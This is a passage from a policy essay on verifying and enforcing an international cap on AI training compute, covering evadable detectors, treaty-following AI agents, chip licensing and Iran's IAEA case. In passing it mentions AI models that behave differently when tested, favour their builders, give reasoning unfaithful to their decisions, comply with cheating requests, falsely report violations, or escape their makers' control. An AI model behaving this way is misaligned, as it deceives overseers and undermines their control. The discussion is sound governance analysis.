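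This is why Cankaya has each party bring its own computers and compare the results. A simple program is easier to share, because experts from both countries could read all 400 decision trees in a random forest and test it on their own chips. But a government that knows how the detector works can find ways to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari used this knowledge to build disguises that escaped their existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time, until they retrained it. The parties would have to choose between a detector that both can examine and one that is harder to evade, or rely on checks that remain expensive to evade even when everyone knows how they work.

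### AI that follows treaties

Governments could also build the rules into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's instruction to set up a training run above the cap.

In the version the article describes in most detail, the agent reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that the task might violate and interprets them. If the text is unclear, it may consult other law or the rulings of a body set up under the treaty. It then estimates how likely the action is to violate the treaty, and refuses if the risk is above an accepted level.

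The main attraction of such agents is that states could commit to a treaty with less intrusive inspection. The agents could also make up for the loss of human whistleblowers. An engineer may refuse to join a secret project, or report it, but an AI agent loyal only to its government would do neither. The article cites experiments in which machines were much more likely than people to comply with requests to cheat.

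AI isn't reliable enough for monitoring yet. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, two legal scholars, found that language models could correctly explain how to identify a rule of customary international law, but follow-up questions revealed that the models had used a general literature search to reach their own answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not show how it reached its decision. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and may favor the interests of whoever built them.

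For a compute cap, the larger problem is proving that a government uses only AI agents that follow the treaty. Another country would have to check which agents run on the government's computers and whether anyone has altered those agents, which is harder than checking for large training runs. Officials could also start a forbidden run themselves, without using an agent. Treaty-following agents could make some violations less likely, but they wouldn't replace counting chips or checking what the chips do.

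### When better analysis makes agreement harder

A more capable monitor can also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Daley argues that software good enough to detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of broken chips may show how dependable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by combining these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected government also has to consider what better software might find in the same data years later. It therefore has another reason to withhold data, which adds to the cycle of doubts and new demands for access.

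The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would take at least two readings a second, or 63 million a year. The rhythm of a training run depends partly on the size of the model, the type of chip and how the chips are connected. A better analyst might be able to work out some of those details from readings collected only to detect training.

How serious this problem is depends on what information leaves the data center. If the detector runs inside and sends out only a yes or a no, a more intelligent detector can't send out more than a simple one. Daley calls for separating evidence of compliance from other secrets in this way, and wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not against a hostile state. A treaty also can't prevent intelligence agencies from using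 better AI on information they already have.

Daley's argument is a good reason to use the least capable monitor that can do the job. If a small program detects training well enough, adding a much more capable AI would increase the fear of spying without improving detection much.

### Reporting and shutting down

Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting their classifier to chips that automatically slow down forbidden work. The classifier would still be 400 decision trees, but it would control what a country's data centers could do. If a million chips were serving customers and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of them, about 30,600 would slow down at any given moment. Anyone who could alter the classifier or forge the readings could stop many more.

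Controlling chips this way takes very little intelligence. Aguirre's remote governor needs only to withhold its regular permission, which a timer could do. Yet a rival with that control over another country's large clusters would have considerable strategic power, because it could threaten to shut down that country's businesses, laboratories and some of its military planning.

An AI system that can only write reports, however capable, has to persuade officials to act. They could ask for its evidence, get a second opinion or ignore the report. The system could still do serious harm, for example by falsely reporting a secret training run during a crisis, and its influence would grow if officials stopped checking its evidence. Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately didn't connect Clio, its system for spotting patterns of misuse in conversations with Claude, to automatic enforcement. AI monitors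 for a treaty could have the same restriction, and inspectors would have to check that nobody removed it later.

Shutdowns take longer when people must approve them. Officials could spend a week examining an alarm about a 100-day training run and still stop the run before it finished. If better methods eventually cut such runs to a few hours, governments would face much more pressure to let a machine shut down the chips without human approval.

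## Stopping a violator once it is found

An inspectorate can tell governments that a state has broken a compute cap, but it can't make the state stop. At both the IAEA and the OPCW, staff collect evidence, member governments decide what it means, and states apply whatever pressure follows. The nuclear process for turning evidence into pressure is the most developed, and the long dispute over Iran has tested almost all of it.

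### From a finding to the Security Council

Inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who reports to a 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, call on it to correct the violation, and report it to the UN Security Council. No country has a veto on the Board. The Board votes separately on the finding and the referral, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, so it can find a violation without referring the state to the Security Council.

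The UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions on a violator, or authorize force. Either decision takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. They can't veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so a permanent member can't prevent a debate about a violation. In March 2026 Russia and China objected to a session on Iran, but the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

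After the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, nobody blocked action. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

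The 2015 deal included a way around the veto, known as "snapback". A participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single member could bring the sanctions back even if the others objected. A treaty on compute could use the same mechanism if governments agreed on the penalties in advance.

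### Iran before the strikes

The case began when inspectors found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction. About two years into the inquiry, Grossi told the Board that questions about four locations were still open, according to the International Crisis Group.

Inspectors were meanwhile losing access. The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new plants. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed to monitor the deal. The IAEA (2025) reports that it lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges as a result, and that it will not be able to restore this knowledge.

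On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not fully cooperated since 2019 over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors visit. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, so the visit never took place. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. The United States attacked three sites on June 22.

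Just before the attack, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60 percent, this would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Despite their lost access, inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98 percent, of this material, the most dangerous that Iran had declared.

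### The inspectors' partial return

The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, though Grossi insisted that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections elsewhere.

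The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged plant at least once, except for one in the early stages of construction. Iran did not let them into any of the damaged plants. The agency had told Iran in July 2025 that the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was already overdue, according to its 2025 report of the same title.

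Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned on September 27. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals with Iran and penalize work on ballistic missiles, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The restored resolutions also require Iran to suspend all enrichment and the IAEA to verify the suspension. On November 20, the Board asked Grossi to report regularly on the sanctions resolutions and the uranium stockpile, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

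### A second war and a blocked referral

In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Days earlier, Iran had written that normal inspections were not practical while threats of attack continued, and that removing the threats would make more cooperation possible. Grossi answered that Iran could not attach this condition to its obligations.

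The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, and inspectors stopped work. A settlement seemed near for a while that summer. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Grossi expected to get into the enrichment sites under an interim memorandum between Washington and Tehran. But inspectors have visited only Bushehr since the war began. In a November report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors back in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

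The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China were two of the three votes against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because the two countries would block any action in the Council, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

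Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions. The panel had never been formed because governments hadn't agreed on its members. The sanctions committee has had no chair all year and can't do any work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia and China say that snapback was unlawful and that the sanctions expired in October 2025. Snapback restored the sanctions despite their opposition, but it couldn't make the two countries help enforce them.

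### What detection and force achieved

The inspectors did their job in Iran. They found the uranium traces and persuaded most of the Board. But after more than five years of questions, UN sanctions and two wars, Iran still has not given an explanation that satisfies the inspectors.

Military strikes, by contrast, seem to have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no activity to repair the bombed plants since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But the agency has lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, and it can't check because, as Grossi said in Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, "nothing replaces access".

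The attacks also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* points out that Israel struck in 2025 a day after the Board's finding, and that the 2026 war started a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing doesn't prove that the agency's work led to either war, but Iran argues that Western governments use the agency as a tool of war. Iran's ambassador says safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, replies that, according to the agency, no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning.

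A strike on a data center could have the same result. It would destroy the chips in the building, but the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere, and inspectors would probably lose access to the country's other chips. But a replacement cluster would be harder to hide than uranium. A few trucks could carry 440 kilograms of uranium, whereas completing a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days takes 289,000 H100s and a large power supply.

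Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI. The Board made its referral 454 days after its finding, long enough for four consecutive 100-day training runs. Even snapback takes 30 days, almost a third of one run, and sanctions would not themselves shut down any chips.

### Cutting off chips and money

The mildest way to put pressure on a violator is to stop selling it chips, spare parts and chipmaking equipment. This requires cooperation from the few countries that dominate the supply chain, but no access to the violator's territory. It would stop a company or small state that was still building its cluster.

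Cutting off chip supplies does little to stop a violator that already has enough chips. If 10 percent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace any, it would still lose less than 3 percent during a 100-day training run. The cutoff would hurt more over several years, as the violator's chips wore out and everyone else's got faster. China could partly escape it by making its own chips, though they would probably be slower or fewer at first.

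Governments can also fine the violator, freeze its assets or shut its companies out of their markets. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of 289,000 H100s (about $8.7 billion at $30,000 each). A ban from the American and European markets would deter a company much more.

Sanctions can also deter states that depend on trade, but countries that impose them lose trade too, and others may replace them as buyers and suppliers. Years of sanctions may have helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but their return in 2025 has not restored inspections. Stopping a training run requires results within weeks, and sanctions rarely work that fast.

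### Chips that stop without a license

A chip could be built to stop on its own unless someone regularly renews its license. Aguirre's remote governor works on this principle. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a key for checking digital signatures.
2. A licensing body signs a short message naming the chip and the date until which it may run.
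3. The chip checks the signature and runs at full speed until that date.
4. If no new license arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The chip has to stop by default. If it stopped only on receiving a shutdown command, a violator could keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. A chip that needs a license stops when the license expires, even if it is offline.

The length of each license determines how much computing a violator can do after the licensing body refuses to renew. A cluster of 289,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed performs about 10^25 FLOP a day. With a fresh 30-day license, it could complete almost a third of a 10^27 FLOP run before the license expired. A country using a million H100s could finish the whole run in 29 days, within the term of a fresh license. Limiting that country to a tenth of the run would require licenses that last no more than three days. But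 then a three-day failure at the licensing body would shut off the chips that hospitals, banks and laboratories rely on.

A license could instead allow a set number of operations. This would stop the owner from saving up time on idle chips. But serving customers also uses operations, so the license alone couldn't prevent the owner from using them for forbidden training.

Chips already in use don't have this licensing mechanism, so somebody would have to replace or modify them. A government with physical possession of the chips could also try to break the protection, and might practice on a few before openly defying the cap. Licensing therefore seems effective against companies and most small states, but it might only delay a great power.

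### Who holds the keys

If one government controlled all the licenses, its rivals would have good reason to refuse the chips.

Several parties can share control using a threshold signature, a cryptographic method in which a license is valid only if a set number of them sign it. If there are n key holders and k must sign, then:

refusals needed to stop a chip = n − k + 1

| Rule for renewal | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Main risk |
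|---|---|---|
| Either of two rivals can sign | 2 | A violator renews its own licenses |
| Both rivals must sign | 1 | Either can shut down the other |
| Three of five holders must sign | 3 | A violator with two allies keeps running |
| Four of five holders must sign | 2 | Two hostile holders can shut down anyone |

Choosing how many holders must sign to keep chips running is like choosing between an ordinary Security Council resolution and snapback. Requiring most holders to sign makes it harder for a violator to protect itself, but leaves an innocent country more exposed to blackmail. Requiring only a few signatures has the opposite risks. Three of five seems a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent of each other, though Iran's experience suggests that great powers may vote based on their alliances rather than the evidence.

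Splitting the key also doesn't help if the manufacturer has secretly built in another one, so rival governments would have to inspect the chip's design and manufacture. A nuclear power would probably insist on unlicensed chips for its armed forces, and that exemption could be large enough to hide a forbidden run.

### Sabotage and strikes

States can also attack a forbidden project directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of such attacks could keep the major powers from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

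The attacks would escalate. A state could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training run through hackers or insiders. If that failed, it could openly disable the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that major powers already face this threat from one another, whether or not they have agreed to it.

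MAIM depends on detection far more than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can threaten to retaliate after an attack because its submarines and hidden missiles would survive, but a state threatened by a rival's AI has to act before the AI is finished, since afterwards it may be too late.

Critics have therefore concentrated on detection. The AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem questions whether states can reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. A state might start a needless war if it overestimates its rival's progress, or act too late if it underestimates it. An agreed cap would help, because inspectors can estimate whether a run has passed 10^27 FLOP more easily than spies can judge whether a model is about to become superintelligent. A cap wouldn't help detect a breakthrough that needed little compute.

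Another objection is that the threat encourages states to hide and fortify their data centers. Iran's nuclear program gives this some support. In September 2026, President Trump threatened to bomb a heavily fortified mountain site near Natanz that the United States suspected of housing nuclear work. A defender of MAIM could reply that a large data center is harder to bury than a centrifuge hall, because it needs hundreds of megawatts and has to get rid of the heat. An attacker that could cut the power might not need to reach the chips. This reply is fairly strong for a 400-megawatt site but weak for a 5-megawatt one.

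Escalation is the most serious worry. Missiles aimed at a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a nuclear war, and even a cyberattack on a power plant could kill people and provoke retaliation. Sabotage that looks like an accident carries less risk, but it also deters less, since the victim may not know that anyone did it or why. Two states could agree beforehand on which attacks would be an acceptable response to a violation. The attacked state probably still wouldn't stay calm, but a clear rule might at least keep it from mistaking the attack for the start of a wider war.

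### What MIRI's draft agreement would do

In MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would respond to violations with roughly escalating measures. Scher and colleagues list export controls on AI chips and on what factories need to make them, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupting a project to build superintelligence "if needed". The companion text to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is more explicit. It would let members use cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, take military action to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including countries that had never signed.

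The coalition would also offer countries rewards for joining, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to sign once they understand the danger, and think a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress AI development in the rest.

Enforcement has to reach everyone because anyone left out could catch up. By one estimate, if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That would leave time for sanctions and a chip cutoff to work, which makes the plan fairly credible against third countries.

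It is much less clear what would happen if the violator were the United States or China, which both sit on the council that governs the agreement. The draft gives special weight to each country's own efforts to check on the other. Enforcement would presumably work the same way, so if one country broke the agreement, the other would have to decide for itself whether to leave it, impose penalties or attack.

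### A company, a small state and a nuclear power

How much power it takes to stop a violator depends mostly on what the violator needs from others.

| | Company | Small state | Nuclear-armed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others control | Its buildings, bank accounts and electricity | Its chip supply and much of its trade | Some of its trade, perhaps some chip parts |
| Most useful means | Court order, arrest, disconnection | Chip cutoff, expired licenses, sanctions, threat of strikes | Early warning, sabotage, the threat that others will respond |
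| Who has to act | Its own government | The major powers and chipmaking countries | Another major power |
| How enforcement could fail | Its government protects it | A major power protects it | It retaliates |

If a government wants the cap to hold, it can stop a company through ordinary policing. Officials can order the company to stop and have its power cut off within hours. If the government secretly supports the company, the state itself is violating the cap.

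No police force has authority over a small state, but such a state probably can't make advanced chips, and a united group of major powers could do great harm to its economy. Iran shows how much depends on that unity. It is neither very small nor dependent on imported technology for enrichment, but its main protection in the Security Council has been two vetoes. A small state can also become harder to stop if it resists long enough. In 1992 North Korea was a weak country whose account of its plutonium was suspicious, and it now has nuclear weapons.

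A nuclear power is the violator most likely to require an enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody can arrest its leaders or safely invade it. It can veto UN sanctions if it is a permanent member of the Security Council, and it may already have more than enough chips.

### Does stopping a nuclear power take dominance?

To deter a nuclear power, others only have to make cheating a bad bet. As with a covert adversary, this depends on probabilities and stakes: the chance p that others stop a forbidden run in time, the violator's loss L if they do, and its gain G if they don't. It has no reason to try when:

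p × L > (1 − p) × G

Suppose a violator's leaders think a lasting monopoly on superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, a number chosen only for illustration. If others have a 90 percent chance of stopping the training run, the loss from being stopped has to exceed about $1.1 trillion to deter them. At 99 percent, it has to exceed about $100 billion, and at 99.9 percent, about $10 billion.

If enforcers can detect the run but not stop it, the violator keeps what it gains. If it gains a lasting monopoly, it may be able to escape any later punishment. Sanctions that would take years to hurt won't deter a government that expects to dominate the world by then. Punishment after the run is nearly useless against this kind of violator, so enforcement depends on interrupting the run.

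An enforcer needs far less than dominance to interrupt a run. It has to find the cluster and disable its chips, power or cooling before the run finishes. Two rivals could each be able to do this even if neither could dictate the other's laws or take its territory.

Enforcers would have to be able to stop a violator more than once. If a violator can make ten attempts and enforcers have a 99 percent chance of stopping each, there is still almost a 10 percent chance that at least one will succeed. After the first violation, somebody has to remove the chips or get inspectors back in, or the violator can keep trying. Bombing has not achieved the equivalent with Iran's nuclear program, and a nuclear-armed country would be even less likely to give in.

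A violator with nuclear weapons might also deter its rivals by threatening nuclear war over an attack on its data centers. But the rivals would lose roughly as much from a lasting monopoly as the violator would gain, so they have about as much reason to act as it has to continue. Nuclear threats work best when they protect something that matters more to the side making them, such as its own survival. It is uncertain how well they would protect a training run that the other side also saw as a matter of survival.

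Rivals could also try to make the monopoly short. If they kept enough chips to start their own runs as soon as they detected a violation, the cheater's lead might last only weeks or months. This would make cheating less tempting, but if someone cheated anyway, the rivals' runs would restart the race that the cap was meant to prevent. A short lead also would not protect anyone if the first superintelligence escaped its makers' control.

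That last possibility also affects the value of G. Leaders who expect to control a superintelligence may think getting it is worth almost any risk, but those who think it would probably escape have little to gain from being first, so a moderate chance of interruption could be enough to deter them.
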